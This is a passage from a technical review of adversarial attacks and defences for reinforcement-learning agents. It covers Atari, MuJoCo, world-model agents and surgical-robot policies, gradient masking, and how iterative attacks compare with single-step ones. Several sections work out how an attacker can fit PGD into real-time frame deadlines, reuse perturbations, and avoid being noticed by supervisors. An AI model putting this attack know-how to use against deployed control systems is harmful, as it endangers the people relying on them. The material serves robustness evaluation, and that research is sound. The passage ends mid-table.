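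The collapses above occurred at a large budget, 8/255, or about 0.031. Kos and Song re-trained at 0.001 and 0.005, which are about 31 and 6 times smaller. If their network was nearly linear over such short distances, FGSM was a good approximation to the inner maximum and catastrophic overfitting was less likely. But their inputs and network were different, so the smaller budgets alone do not rule out overfitting of this kind. A direct test would record the return under both FGSM and well-run PGD throughout re-training and look for a point where the two diverge.

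### Classifiers trained by policy gradient

Reinforcement learning might also mask gradients without any adversarial training. Zou, Singelée and colleagues tested this on image classifiers in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (June 2026). Their network sampled a class label as its action and received a reward of 1 if the label was correct. It explored by picking a label at random half the time. They compared it with a supervised network of the same six-layer design.

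Under 250 steps of PGD on CIFAR-10, the policy-gradient network kept 55.77% accuracy and the supervised network kept 5.00%. The advantage almost disappeared under APGD-CE, where they kept 16.71% and 15.42%, respectively.

These two comparisons may use different kinds of budget. The PGD test allowed perturbations of Euclidean length up to 7.0, but the paper does not name the norm for AutoAttack. The supervised network did better under AutoAttack, supposedly the stronger attack, than under PGD, so the permitted perturbations probably differed. The AutoAttack figures resemble the PGD figures for an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, under which the supervised network kept 13.35% and the policy-gradient network 15.76%. The drop from 56% to 17% may therefore come partly from a change of norm.

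The transfer results are cleaner evidence of masking because the Euclidean budget stays at 7.0. Perturbations computed on the supervised network reduced the policy-gradient network's accuracy to 8.29%, while those computed on the policy-gradient network itself reduced it only to 48.84%. More harmful perturbations therefore existed, but PGD on the policy-gradient network did not find them. During the attack, successive gradients on the supervised network had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. On the policy-gradient network, the similarity fell to low or negative values, so the steps often worked against each other.

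Zou and colleagues also trained both kinds of network on FGSM perturbations of 3/255 using TRADES, a method that balances clean accuracy against a penalty for outputs that change under attack. The supervised FGSM-trained baseline had an accuracy of 24.87% under APGD-CE and 21.77% under APGD-T and FAB-T. The policy-gradient version had accuracies of 36.27% and 35.4%, respectively.

AutoAttack normally runs each attack only on the images on which the previous attacks failed, and the paper's figures never rise from one attack to the next. They are probably running totals, so the last entries, 19.55% and 32.41%, best summarize the whole test. Some masking remains even in the stronger network. Under the Euclidean budget, perturbations computed on the network itself left it with 46.91% accuracy, but those computed on the supervised FGSM-trained network left it with only 22.56%.

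These networks are not sequential agents. Each episode consists of one image and one guess, the guess does not affect the next image, and the reward comes from a true label. The objective is also closer to supervised learning than its name suggests. Only correct guesses contribute to the update, and with ten classes the network guesses the correct label $y$ with probability $0.05+0.5\,\pi(y\mid x)$. The average update is therefore

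$$\big(0.05+0.5\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

This is the usual supervised update, except that images the network gets badly wrong can have as little as one eleventh the weight of those it confidently gets right. The policy-gradient networks also trained for 2,000 epochs, compared with 100 for the supervised ones. The unstable gradients could come from the weighting, the randomness of the guesses or the longer training. An agent that learns from delayed rewards shares only some of these features.

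## What re-trained agents score under iterative attacks

An image classifier trained on a single-step attack can lose all its robustness to iterative ones. The best-known measurements on agents come from Zhang and colleagues, who in 2020 ran PGD against Atari agents that had trained with half of their frames under attack. All four agents lost nearly all of their score. This resembles the classifiers' failure, but the experiment lacks the comparison needed to show that the extra steps caused the drop.

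### Atari agents under ten-step PGD

Each agent was a DQN trained for six million frames. The attacker used ten steps of PGD to change each pixel of the agent's observations by at most 1/255, which is one brightness level in an ordinary image file. The table gives the average return over 50 episodes, first without an attack and then under PGD. The two SA-DQN agents were trained with an added penalty, explained below.

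| Agent | Pong | Freeway | BankHeist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | 21.0 → −21.0 | 34.0 → 0.0 | 1,308 → 56 |
| DQN with half its training frames attacked | 10.1 → −21.0 | 25.4 → 0.0 | 1,126 → 9 |
| SA-DQN, penalty computed with PGD | 21.0 → 21.0 | 33.9 → 23.7 | 1,245 → 1,006 |
| SA-DQN, penalty computed with convex relaxation | 21.0 → 21.0 | 30.0 → 30.0 | 1,235 → 1,232 |

In the fourth game, RoadRunner, the agent trained under attack scored 22,944 without an attack and 14 with one. The SA-DQN agent with convex relaxation scored 44,638 and 44,732, a difference well within the variation between episodes.

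In the three games in the table, training under attack lowered the clean score and did not measurably improve the score under PGD. In Pong and Freeway, both the ordinary agent and the one trained under attack got the lowest possible score under PGD, so these results cannot show whether either was less fragile. A smaller attack budget might have separated them. In BankHeist, where the scores could still differ, the ordinary agent did slightly better under attack.

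Neither the main text nor the appendix on DQN training names the attack used during training. Zhang and colleagues cite *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger* for this baseline. That paper used FGSM, so they probably did too.

More seriously, Zhang and colleagues report no scores for these agents under FGSM or random noise. The agents may have resisted FGSM and lost only to the iterative attack, as one would expect from Kos and Song's remark about slower attacks. Or FGSM might have defeated them too, in which case the training had failed to protect them. Zhang and colleagues do mention that the earlier FGSM training raised the Pong score under attack from −21 to −5, which suggests partial protection, but those were different agents in a different implementation.

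### The penalty behind SA-DQN

SA stands for "state-adversarial". SA-DQN minimises the usual Q-learning error plus a small multiple of

$$\mathcal{R}(\theta)=\sum_x \max\Big\{\max_{\|\eta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \max_{a\neq a^*}\big(Q(x+\eta,a)-Q(x+\eta,a^*)\big),\ -c\Big\}$$

Here $x$ runs over a batch of clean observations, and $a^*$ is the action with the highest estimate at $x$. For each observation, the trainer looks for the perturbation that most favours another action over $a^*$. The penalty reaches its minimum once the estimate for $a^*$ exceeds that of every other action by at least $c$, even under that perturbation. The Carlini-Wagner attack is designed to reduce this same margin.

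Only the Q-learning error pushes $a^*$ to be a good action, and it uses only clean observations. The agent also sees clean frames when it plays during training, so perturbations enter only through the penalty. Zhang and colleagues left the penalty out for the first 1.5 million frames so that the agent could learn to play, then raised the perturbation budget from zero over the next four million.

The PGD version of SA-DQN approximates the inner maximum with an attack, so it may miss the worst perturbation. The other version uses convex relaxation to calculate an upper bound on the rival action's advantage over the chosen one. If the bound is below zero, no perturbation within the budget can change the action. On one graphics card, training took about 15 hours for an ordinary DQN, 40 for the PGD version and 50 for the relaxation version.

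Using convex relaxation, Zhang and colleagues certified every action in the Pong and Freeway test episodes and 98.4% of the actions in BankHeist. No attack at this budget can therefore lower the score in those Pong and Freeway episodes. In RoadRunner they certified only 47.5% of the actions. The evidence that the rest are robust is that PGD did not lower the return with either ten or fifty steps.

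The PGD version has no certified actions in any of the four games. It may still be robust, because the bounds can be too loose to certify an action that no perturbation can change. But its scores come from a ten-step test similar to the attack used in its training, and the test's short steps reach only part of the permitted set.

### Simulated robots under weak and strong attacks

Zhang and colleagues also tested agents in MuJoCo, a physics simulator where the observations are quantities such as joint angles and speeds. Some of these agents used deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which learns a critic and a policy that gives one fixed action for each observation. For the regularised DDPG agents, the penalty is the largest distance a perturbation can move the action.

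The table gives average returns over 50 episodes on Hopper, the one-legged robot, and Inverted Pendulum, a pole balanced on a cart. For each method, the returns come from one of 11 trained agents, the one whose return under its strongest attack was the median.

| Agent | No attack | Random | Critic | MAD | Robust Sarsa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, ordinary | 3,302 | 3,086 | 2,504 | 2,745 | 606 |
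| Hopper, half of training steps attacked | 2,694 | 2,316 | 1,789 | 1,497 | 41 |
| Hopper, regularised with convex relaxation | 3,128 | 3,036 | 2,546 | 2,959 | 1,258 |
| Pendulum, ordinary | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 92 |
| Pendulum, half of training steps attacked | 1,000 | 1,000 | 703 | 238 | 39 |
| Pendulum, regularised with convex relaxation | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The attack-trained Hopper agent keeps 86% of its return under random perturbations, 66% under the critic attack and 1.5% under Robust Sarsa, so testing it only with random perturbations would overstate its robustness. The overstatement is even clearer for the ordinary pendulum agent, which got a perfect score under random perturbations, the critic attack and MAD, while Robust Sarsa reduced its return to 92 at the same budget.

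Combining attacks does not guarantee a stronger one. The attack-trained Hopper agent had a return of 1,503 under the weighted mixture of Robust Sarsa and MAD, compared with 41 under Robust Sarsa alone. The best measure of an agent's robustness is therefore its lowest return across several separate attacks, though its return under the worst possible attack could be even lower.

These agents trained on the critic attack, which takes several gradient steps, not on noise or a single-step attack. The results therefore show that training on a poorly aimed iterative attack can leave an agent vulnerable to a better-aimed one. They are only indirect evidence about agents re-trained on FGSM.

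The regularised agents did better, though not uniformly. The regularised Hopper agent still lost 60% of its return under Robust Sarsa. But on the Humanoid, a regularised PPO agent averaged 6,624 without an attack and 6,074 under the strongest one, while ordinary PPO averaged 5,271 and 884.

### Failed training and failed robustness

A low return under attack is evidence of poor robustness only if the agent played well without the attack, and many of the PPO agents did not. Agents attacked during half of their training steps had clean returns of 174 on Hopper, −11 on Walker2d and 234 on Humanoid, while the ordinary agents averaged 3,168, 4,620 and 5,271. Their lowest returns under attack were 42, −12 and 98. These agents had hardly learned to walk, so their returns are weak evidence of how attacks affect a working policy.

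The training attack may partly explain the poor results. For PPO, the trainer searched for observations with a low estimated $V$, which don't necessarily cause bad actions. The agents therefore trained on distorted observations but may not have seen the most harmful ones.

In other rows, the two kinds of failure can be told apart because the agents kept most of their skill. The attack-trained BankHeist agent had 86% of the ordinary agent's clean score, the Freeway agent 75% and the Hopper DDPG agent 82%, while the pendulum agent had a perfect score. All four fell to near the bottom under the strongest attack. The Pong agent is an intermediate case, since it had lost half its winning margin but still beat its opponent by ten points. For the DDPG agents trained with half of their steps attacked, the paper's summary table repeats the ordinary agents' clean returns, so the figures here come from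 the full table in the appendix.

A third possibility is that an agent scores higher under attack than without one, as happened on Walker2d. A DDPG agent attacked at every training step averaged 462 without an attack, 751 under random perturbations and 809 under the critic attack it had trained on. With 50 episodes each, the gap between 462 and 809 is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance for this agent. The agent had never acted on clean observations during training, and it seems to have become better at handling disturbed ones. Measuring its robustness to the critic attack as a percentage of its clean return would give an absurd 175%.

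A researcher can test whether extra attack steps defeat a re-trained agent by freezing its weights and running it from the same starting positions without an attack, under noise, under FGSM, and under PGD with increasing numbers of steps, all at the same budget. The PGD steps must be large enough to cross the permitted range, and PGD needs several random starts. If the return stays high under noise and FGSM but falls as the number of PGD steps grows, the re-training protected the agent only against weak attacks. If the return already falls under FGSM, the re-training did not work.

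The test also needs a control agent with the same amount of extra training on clean frames, and at least one attack budget small enough to keep scores above the minimum. Each kind of agent should be trained several times, because fifty episodes with one agent measure that agent accurately but show little about how another training run would turn out.

### Why training under attack is unstable

Behzadan and Munir (2017) trained Pong and Breakout agents until the return was close to its peak, then began perturbing their observations with FGSM. When they perturbed 20% or 40% of the frames, the return fell and then recovered, and the final agents played almost as well without perturbations as the original ones. When they perturbed 80% or all of the frames, the agents did not recover during the experiment and also played badly without perturbations.

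Zhang and colleagues' proportion of 50% lies between the levels agents recovered from and those they did not. This may be why their agents lost only part of their clean score.

Behzadan and Munir's explanation involves the replay memory, where a DQN stores its past observations and from which it draws random samples for training. Perturbed frames therefore have little influence until enough of them have accumulated. FGSM also computes each perturbation against the agent's current weights, but the agent may train on the stored frame much later. By then its weights have changed, so the perturbation may be much less harmful to it.

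A classifier's label stays the same during training, whereas a DQN computes its own targets. For each stored step it trains $Q(x,a)$ towards

$$y=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(x',a')$$

where $x'$ is the next observation. If a perturbation of $x'$ can shift the highest estimate by up to $\delta$, the target can be wrong by $\gamma\delta$. The network learns this error and uses it in the target for the step before, and so on back through the episode. In the worst case the errors add up to

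$$\gamma\delta+\gamma^2\delta+\gamma^3\delta+\dots=\frac{\gamma\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

which is 99 times $\delta$ for the usual $\gamma=0.99$. An attack during training also changes what the agent experiences. If it makes the agent lose early, the agent rarely reaches the later situations that it would need to practise.

Under attack, there may be no best policy for training to find. Zhang and colleagues prove this with a game that has three states and two actions. Action 2 earns a reward in state 1, and action 1 earns one in states 2 and 3. Without an attacker, the best policy has a discounted return of 100 from every state. If the attacker can disguise any state as any other, it can make this policy choose wrongly every time and earn nothing. A policy that picks actions at random earns 50 from every state, because the disguise doesn't affect its choices. A policy that always takes action 1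 earns 100 from states 2 and 3 but nothing from state 1. So neither of these two policies is better in every state, and Zhang and colleagues show that no other policy is best in all three.

An attacker limited to 1/255 cannot make one Atari frame look like any other. The example therefore shows what can go wrong in principle, but the corrupted targets are a more likely reason for the poor Atari training runs.

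### A student network trained on one-step perturbations

Fischer, Stalder and colleagues (2019), in *Online Robustness Training for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, kept the perturbations away from the Q-learning targets by using two networks. The first is an ordinary Q-network that learns from clean frames. The second, called the student, plays the game and learns to imitate the Q-network's preferred action. In the robust version, RS-DQN, the student has to do so on perturbed frames:

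$$L=-\log S\Big(\arg\max_a Q(x,a)\ \Big|\ x+\eta\Big)$$

where $S(a\mid x)$ is the probability that the student's outputs assign to action $a$, and the trainer computes $\eta$ against the student. The label comes from a network that never trains on perturbed frames, so an attack that fools the student cannot corrupt the label directly.

The trainer computed $\eta$ with one PGD step from the clean frame, using a step size equal to the budget of 0.004, which is equivalent to FGSM. Fischer and colleagues then tested the agents with 1, 4 and 50 steps at the same budget. Their experiment is the closest of those discussed here to the test described above. The table also includes ordinary DQNs trained with reversed FGSM perturbations throughout. For these, the trainer subtracted the FGSM perturbation instead of adding it, which made the agent's preferred action look even better. All figures are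 averages over 15 episodes.

| Game | Agent | No attack | 1 step | 4 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | RS-DQN | 29.3 | 28.4 | 27.9 | 28.1 |
| Freeway | DQN, reversed FGSM | 21.7 | 23.1 | 22.5 | 21.2 |
| Bank Heist | RS-DQN | 113 | 97 | 121 | 160 |
| Bank Heist | DQN, reversed FGSM | 220 | 139 | 45 | 42 |
| Pong | RS-DQN | 16.7 | 16.2 | 15.9 | 16.8 |
| Pong | DQN, reversed FGSM | 20.5 | −5.8 | −12.9 | −13.7 |
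| Boxing | RS-DQN | 93.3 | 62.9 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
| Boxing | DQN, reversed FGSM | 84.8 | 10.6 | 9.2 | 8.9 |
| Road Runner | RS-DQN | 11,920 | 11,560 | 9,293 | 7,660 |
| Road Runner | DQN, reversed FGSM | 7,067 | 1,313 | 1,267 | 1,247 |

A DQN trained without any perturbations scored zero in Freeway and Road Runner and −21 in Pong under a single step.

The RS-DQN results suggest that single-step training does not always leave an agent open to iterative attacks. In Freeway, Pong and Boxing, a fifty-step attack did about as much harm as a single-step one. In Road Runner the return fell from 11,560 to 7,660, but scores in that game varied so much that the difference is smaller than one standard error. Bank Heist scores also varied widely, which is probably why the agent scored higher under the fifty-step attack than without an attack.

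The DQN trained on reversed perturbations shows the opposite pattern in Pong. Its return dropped from −5.8 under one step to −12.9 under four, a gap of about four standard errors, so the extra steps found perturbations that FGSM missed. But in Freeway, an agent trained the same way kept its score at every number of steps. Whether more steps help the attacker seems to depend on both the game and the training.

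Fischer and colleagues also divided the budget by the number of steps, which limits the test because fifty steps together could move the input no further than a single step. An attack with larger steps and random restarts might lower the RS-DQN scores. Until someone runs one, gradient masking could explain part of the robustness.

Another version of RS-DQN does not depend on attack strength. Its trainer passes the whole range of permitted frames through the student as intervals, and penalises the student if any frame in the range might change the action. On average, Fischer and colleagues could certify the chosen action against changes of 1.1 to 2.0 brightness steps per pixel, depending on the game. Freeway scores barely fell, but the average Pong score was 5.1, compared with 20.2 for an ordinary DQN.

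SA-DQN and RS-DQN both compute their Q-learning targets from clean observations, and both did far better than DQNs trained directly on perturbed frames. How perturbations enter training may therefore matter more than whether one step or many produced them. The two papers don't test this directly, because other things differ between them. In BankHeist, for example, the ordinary DQN averages 1,308 points in one paper and 222 in the other. The RS-DQN scores that Zhang and colleagues quote also come from agents that were exposed to reversed perturbations while playing during training, and from a four-step test instead of a ten-step one.

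None of these experiments tests an agent that, like Kos and Song's, was re-trained on random noise and then played without that noise. The only measurements of such an agent discussed here are Kos and Song's, which used FGSM.

### World-model agents in 2026

Newer agents often contain a world model, a network that predicts how the environment will change. Dreamer, a well-known family of such agents, compresses each camera picture into an internal state, carries that state forward in a recurrent memory, and trains its policy on imagined episodes. Because of this memory, a perturbed picture can influence an agent's later actions even after the attack has stopped.

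Zhang, Tan and colleagues tested four Dreamer-type agents in *ARB4WM* (June 2026), using ten robot-arm tasks from MetaWorld and ten tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, such as walking and balancing a pole. They ran FGSM and ten-step PGD with five objectives, and used random perturbations as a baseline. Their robustness score averages performance over a range of attack budgets, and a score of 1 means maximum performance at every budget.

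R2-Dreamer, the most robust of the four on average, scored 0.873 on the robot-arm tasks under random perturbations and between 0.468 and 0.651 under the gradient attacks. On the Control Suite, it scored 0.819 under random perturbations and between 0.350 and 0.421 under the attacks. Much newer agents therefore still show the gap between noise and computed perturbations that Kos and Song saw in Pong, although at larger perturbation budgets. In the experiments on attack timing, the budget went up to 0.12, which is about thirty times 1/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

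The published scores average the FGSM and PGD results, so they do not isolate the effect of PGD's extra steps. Two of the objectives would also put FGSM at a disadvantage. They measure how far the action distribution or the internal state has moved from its clean value, and like MAD's objective, they have zero gradient at the clean frame, where the procedure starts. FGSM could get a step direction there only from randomness in the agent's internal state.

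Lowering the critic's estimate of $V$ was the most harmful attack objective in 32 of the 80 combinations of agent and task. This is surprising, because a similar attack works poorly on PPO agents. A likely reason is that a Dreamer agent's critic and policy use the same internal state, so a perturbation that distorts this state affects both.

Zhang, Tan and colleagues attacked only the first or second half of each episode on four Control Suite tasks. With the critic objective, R2-Dreamer scored 0.678 under first-half attacks, 0.737 under second-half attacks and 0.442 when every frame was attacked. They attribute the lower score for first-half attacks to errors that persist in the agent's memory. But an agent without memory could show the same difference if early mistakes left the robot in a position that took time to recover from.

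The benchmark used ordinary agents, none of them re-trained on noise or FGSM. It did add Gaussian noise to each picture as a filter before the agent received it, but this recovered little of the lost performance and sometimes reduced performance further. JPEG compression and median filtering recovered more, but much of that gain disappeared when the attacker took the filter into account.

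## What an iterative attack on a policy costs

Later timings show that PGD is faster against an agent than Kos and Song expected. They had thought optimisation-based attacks would be extremely slow. On a graphics card from 2016, about 12 PGD steps fit between two frames of Pong, and ten steps were enough to ruin the performance of the ordinary and attack-trained Atari agents that Zhang and colleagues tested. Fifty steps or a full Carlini-Wagner search would take too long. But an attacker can avoid this time limit by preparing a perturbation in advance or reusing an old one, and a researcher testing an agent in a simulator has no time limit.

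### Passes per observation

The natural unit for measuring an attack's computation is one forward pass, which computes the network's output, plus one backward pass, which computes the gradient with respect to the observation. FGSM needs one pair. The forward pass also gives the preferred action, which FGSM uses as the label, so getting the label takes no extra computation.

PGD with $K$ steps from each of $R$ starting points needs $RK$ pairs, plus $R$ forward passes to find out which result is best. The Carlini-Wagner attack runs $N$ optimisation steps for each of $B$ trial values of the weight $c$, so it needs $BN$ pairs. Five trial values with 1,000 steps each come to 5,000. Schott and colleagues give rough orders of magnitude for these and other attacks:

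| Attack | Passes or queries for one perturbation |
|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 |
| PGD | tens to hundreds |
| DeepFool | tens to hundreds |
| Carlini-Wagner | thousands to tens of thousands |
| AutoAttack | thousands to tens of thousands |
| Gradient-free attacks | hundreds to thousands of queries |
| Learned adversary, after its training | 1 forward pass |

The $R$ restarts in PGD are independent, so an attacker can run them as one batch. The $K$ steps have to run in sequence, because each one needs the gradient at the point where the last one ended. A deadline therefore restricts $K$ much more than $R$. It is especially restrictive for the Carlini-Wagner attack, because each new value of $c$ in the binary search depends on whether the current one worked.

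### The time between two frames

*Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Tekgul and Marchal, 2021) measured the time available to an attacker as the interval between two frames minus the agent's response time. Pong runs at 60 frames per second, or one every 16.7 ms, which left 16.3 ms for an attack on the paper's DQN agent. Computing an FGSM perturbation took 1.3 ms on an Nvidia Quadro P5000 with PyTorch 1.2.

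They did not time PGD. If its running time grows in proportion to the number of steps, their FGSM figures give the last two columns of this table:

| Agent | Time available | One FGSM perturbation | PGD steps that fit | Time for 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, DQN | 16.3 ms | 1.3 ms | 12 | 65 ms |
| Pong, PPO or A2C | 15.7 ms | 2.1 ms | 7 | 105 ms |
| Walker2d, PPO | 7.9 ms | 0.31 ms | 25 | 15.5 ms |
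| Humanoid, PPO | 7.9 ms | 0.35 ms | 22 | 17.5 ms |

The attacker has half as much time with the simulated MuJoCo robots as with Pong, but can take more steps because the robots' observations are short lists of numbers and their networks are small. Twelve steps are also enough to search the set of permitted perturbations properly, because an input value needs only eight steps of a quarter of the budget to cross from one edge of its permitted range to the other.

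The limit for Pong depends on how long the attacker can delay the agent's action. Tekgul and Marchal's agents choose an action every fourth frame and repeat it in between, so they decide every 66.7 ms. An attacker who could use that whole interval would have time for about 51 steps. But the agent decides as soon as the fourth frame arrives, and the attacker can't start on that frame any earlier. Holding it back for 65 ms would make the agent act almost a full decision late. That delay alone could harm its play, and it might reveal the attack. The longer limit is realistic only for an attacker who can tolerate the delay or start from earlier frames.

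Stacked frames cause another difficulty. These agents see the last four frames together, and three of them are already in the agent's memory when the newest arrives. Tekgul and Marchal point out that an attacker using FGSM on the whole stack would have to rewrite that memory. An attacker without such access could perturb only the newest frame each time, and the stack would gradually fill with perturbed frames. The attacker could then search over only a quarter of the input values at each decision. Kos and Song's agent received a single 42×42 frame, so it avoids this problem.

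### Slower hardware and stronger attacks

The assumption that time grows with the number of steps fits the measurements in *ACADIA*, a 2022 study by Ali, Al Ameedi and colleagues of faster iterative attacks, fairly well. On an ordinary cloud processor with no graphics card, FGSM took 6 ms on a Pong DQN and 20 steps of PGD took 94 ms, about 16 times as long. Only two or three steps would fit between frames on that machine, and 20 steps would take longer than even the four-frame interval. The study's own attacks took 82 to 138 ms for 20 steps. *ACADIA* calls anything under 140 ms realistic, which is fast enough for an agent that makes seven decisions a second but too slow for one that plays Pong.

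Their results also show what the extra time can achieve. They attacked an ordinary DQN and one trained with RADIAL, a defence that penalises the network using bounds on how far a perturbation could change its outputs. The gradient-sign attacks had a budget of 8/255. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (2020), which introduced RADIAL, reports robustness at 1/255 without loss of normal play.

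| Attack on Pong | Time per perturbation | Return, ordinary DQN | Return, RADIAL-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 6 ms | −21 | 20.7 |
| Carlini-Wagner, 20 steps | 21 ms | −21 | 20.7 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 94 ms | −21 | −20.9 |
| Carlini-Wagner, 1,000 steps | 716 ms | −21 | 20.9 |

The RADIAL agent withstood FGSM almost perfectly but lost almost all its points to PGD at the same budget. Kos and Song anticipated this pattern in their caveat, although RADIAL is a different defence from re-training on noise or FGSM. The pattern did not appear in every game. In BankHeist, FGSM alone reduced the agent's score to zero, and in RoadRunner the agent scored 247 points under FGSM and 17 under PGD.

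An attack's running time is a poor guide to its strength, as the slowest attack was among the weakest against the RADIAL agent. Ali and colleagues describe no search over $c$, so their value may have been too small. The attack's timings are also odd, since its 1,000 steps work out to 0.7 ms each, while a single FGSM step took 6 ms on the same processor. The attack may have stopped early on many frames.

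Faster hardware helps the attacker, but more efficient software may help more. One forward pass through a typical Atari network takes fewer than ten million multiplications, which a card like the P5000 could in principle finish in microseconds. Most of the 1.3 ms is therefore probably overhead from launching many small operations, and bundling them would allow more attack steps in the same time on the same card.

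Larger policies can take longer to attack. The newest timings come from *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which reports attacks on three policies that control a surgical robot from camera images. The policies had learned from human demonstrations, not from rewards, but PGD works on them in the same way. It took 84–111 ms per image on a policy called ACT, 3.1–3.3 seconds on π0, and 4.6–5.3 seconds on Diffusion Policy. The paper does not give the number of steps or the graphics card. It attributes the differences to model size, but π0 is much larger than Diffusion Policy and was faster to attack. A likelier reason is that π0 and Diffusion Policy both produce an action by refining random noise over several passes, so every gradient has to go back through all of them.

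### Perturbations prepared before the game

All of these timings assume that the attacker computes a new perturbation during play. A *universal perturbation* avoids this. It is a single pattern that the attacker computes in advance and then adds to every observation. Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues introduced the idea for image classifiers in 2017. The attacker records a set of observations $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and solves

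$$\max_{\|\eta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n J(x_i+\eta)$$

This is PGD's problem with the loss averaged over many observations. The attacker can solve it in nearly the same way, by averaging the gradients over a batch before each step. *CIVA* (2026), a study of attacks on world-model agents, describes such a procedure with the KL divergence between action distributions as the loss. The procedure as written starts from $\eta=0$, but in practice it needs a random start for the same reason the MAD attack does.

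To build a pattern, Tekgul and Marchal recorded one episode and kept the states in which the choice of action mattered most, judged by how much the agent's $Q$ estimates differed between actions. They then went through these states one at a time. Whenever the current pattern failed to change the agent's action, they used DeepFool to find the smallest addition that would, added it, and cut the result back to the budget. They stopped once the pattern changed the action in 95% of the recorded states.

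Computing the pattern for the Pong DQN took 36 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 21 seconds. A version that used the same pattern for all four stacked frames took 138 seconds. Adding the finished pattern during play took 0.027 ms, about one six-hundredth of the available time. At a budget of 0.01, the pattern that took 36 seconds reduced the undefended agent's return from 21 to −21. At budgets of 0.004 and above, this type of pattern reduced the agents' return by more than half in every combination of three games and three training algorithms, though FGSM computed for each state was usually stronger.

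The 36 seconds are themselves spent on an iterative search, and the game doesn't limit how long that search can take. *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* (2025) draws the same contrast for policies that imitate demonstrations. FGSM and PGD need resource-intensive access to the network during the attack, while a universal perturbation needs it only beforehand.

This speed makes the attack weaker, because one pattern has to work on every observation. On the surgical robot, a fixed pattern took 0.1 ms to apply. ACT's success rate at removing a piece of foam from a model wound fell from 90% to 60% under the fixed pattern and to zero under PGD, with ten trials in each condition. On the suturing task, the fixed pattern lowered the success rate from 60% to 10%. A hardened agent might withstand a universal perturbation and still fail against PGD, which runs a new search on each frame.

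Jin and colleagues also trained a small network to produce a new perturbation for each picture in a single forward pass, which took 4–20 ms. These perturbations stopped all three policies from completing either task. However, this was a different kind of attack from PGD, because the perturbations imitated changes in lighting and did not have to stay within PGD's limit on individual pixels.

### Perturbations reused from earlier frames

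Kos and Song attacked the baseline Pong agent with FGSM at $\varepsilon=0.001$. Perturbing only every tenth frame did little harm, but computing a perturbation every tenth frame and reusing it on the next nine did as much harm as computing a new one for each frame. Successive frames in Pong look much alike, so a perturbation that misleads the agent on one frame tends to work on the next few.

An attacker who reuses each perturbation for ten frames at 60 frames per second has about 163 ms to compute the next one, enough for some 125 PGD steps at 1.3 ms each. Two differences from Kos and Song's experiments could reduce the benefit. They applied each perturbation immediately to the frame they had computed it for. An attacker who needs 163 ms for the search can use the result only from the tenth frame onwards, so it would be 19 frames old by the end of its use. They also reused only FGSM perturbations.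 PGD fits a perturbation more closely to one frame, so the result may carry over less well to the next. Averaging the gradient over several recent frames would probably help with both problems.

*Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) took reuse much further. It averaged the gradients from the first few frames of an episode, computed a single FGSM perturbation, and added it to all later frames. In the driving simulator TORCS, an undisturbed DQN agent collected a reward of 571 over 500 frames. With a perturbation budget of 0.05, FGSM on every frame reduced this to 5.8, and reusing one perturbation computed from the first ten frames reduced it to 8.6. Random noise reused in the same way had no effect.

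Pan and colleagues classify this attack as fast enough to run in real time, but Tekgul and Marchal found that it took 5.3 seconds on the Pong DQN and concluded that the attacker would have to freeze the game. At 1.3 ms per gradient, 5.3 seconds is enough for about 4,000 gradients, and Pan and colleagues averaged over only 10 or 60. An attacker can also compute each gradient when its frame arrives, which leaves almost no work for the end. The 5.3 seconds therefore seem to come more from Tekgul and Marchal's implementation than from the method.

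Kos and Song's third approach was to choose when to attack. Their agent estimates $V$ as part of its normal forward pass, and they perturbed a frame only when this estimate exceeded 1.4, a sign that the agent was close to scoring. This selected about 120 frames per episode, and attacking them did far more damage than attacking 125 evenly spaced frames.

This kind of timing avoids about 90% of the gradient computations, because an episode had roughly 1,250 frames. It doesn't give the attacker more time on the frames that matter, which probably come in unbroken runs while a point is being decided. But the attacker could combine it with reuse, searching once at the start of such a run and keeping the result until it ends. Kos and Song did not test this combination, and they ran all three experiments on the agent before re-training.

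### Environments that wait

Some systems give the attacker more time because they wait for input before acting. Jin and colleagues attacked a surgical robot that moves only when it receives an image, using access to the network link that carries its video. Although PGD took about five seconds per image against Diffusion Policy, the policy failed in every trial. The delay itself could have caused some of the failures, since the study did not test clean images that arrived equally late.

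The slowness made the attack easier to notice. Nine students watched recordings of the foam task and pressed a key when something looked wrong. They reacted after 1.8 seconds on average under PGD, which visibly slowed the video, compared with 6.3 seconds under the fixed pattern and 5.2 under the trained generator. A supervisor who stops the robot at the first sign of trouble would get some protection from this. A walking robot or a game at 60 frames per second keeps running while the attack is computed, so the deadlines calculated above apply.

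White-box PGD does not need to query the real agent with many versions of the current state or reset the environment between queries. Tekgul and Marchal give these requirements as another reason to rule out iterative attacks, but they apply only to some attacks. An attacker who knows the weights can run the whole search on a copy of the network while the real agent keeps running in its environment. Tekgul and Marchal's own method starts by making such a copy.

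Slowness is a bigger obstacle for an attacker who can query the agent but doesn't have its weights. Pan and colleagues estimated gradients by changing one input value at a time and observing the output, which takes two queries per value, or 14,112 for an 84×84 picture. At 0.37 ms per query, about the response time of Tekgul and Marchal's agent, one gradient would take more than five seconds. Pan and colleagues reduced the number of queries to between about 1,200 and 6,000 by concentrating on regions where the gradient was large, but even 1,200 would take almost half a second. This makes it hard to compute a new perturbation for each frame, but the attacker can still use the queries on the first few frames and reuse the resulting perturbation, as Pan and colleagues did.

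### The evaluator's bill

A researcher who wants to know whether a re-trained agent is robust faces a different cost. The simulator pauses until the next action arrives, so no search can come too late, and only the total computing time matters. For 50 episodes of 1,250 frames at 1.3 ms per step, that total is:

| Attack on every frame | Steps per frame | Total time |
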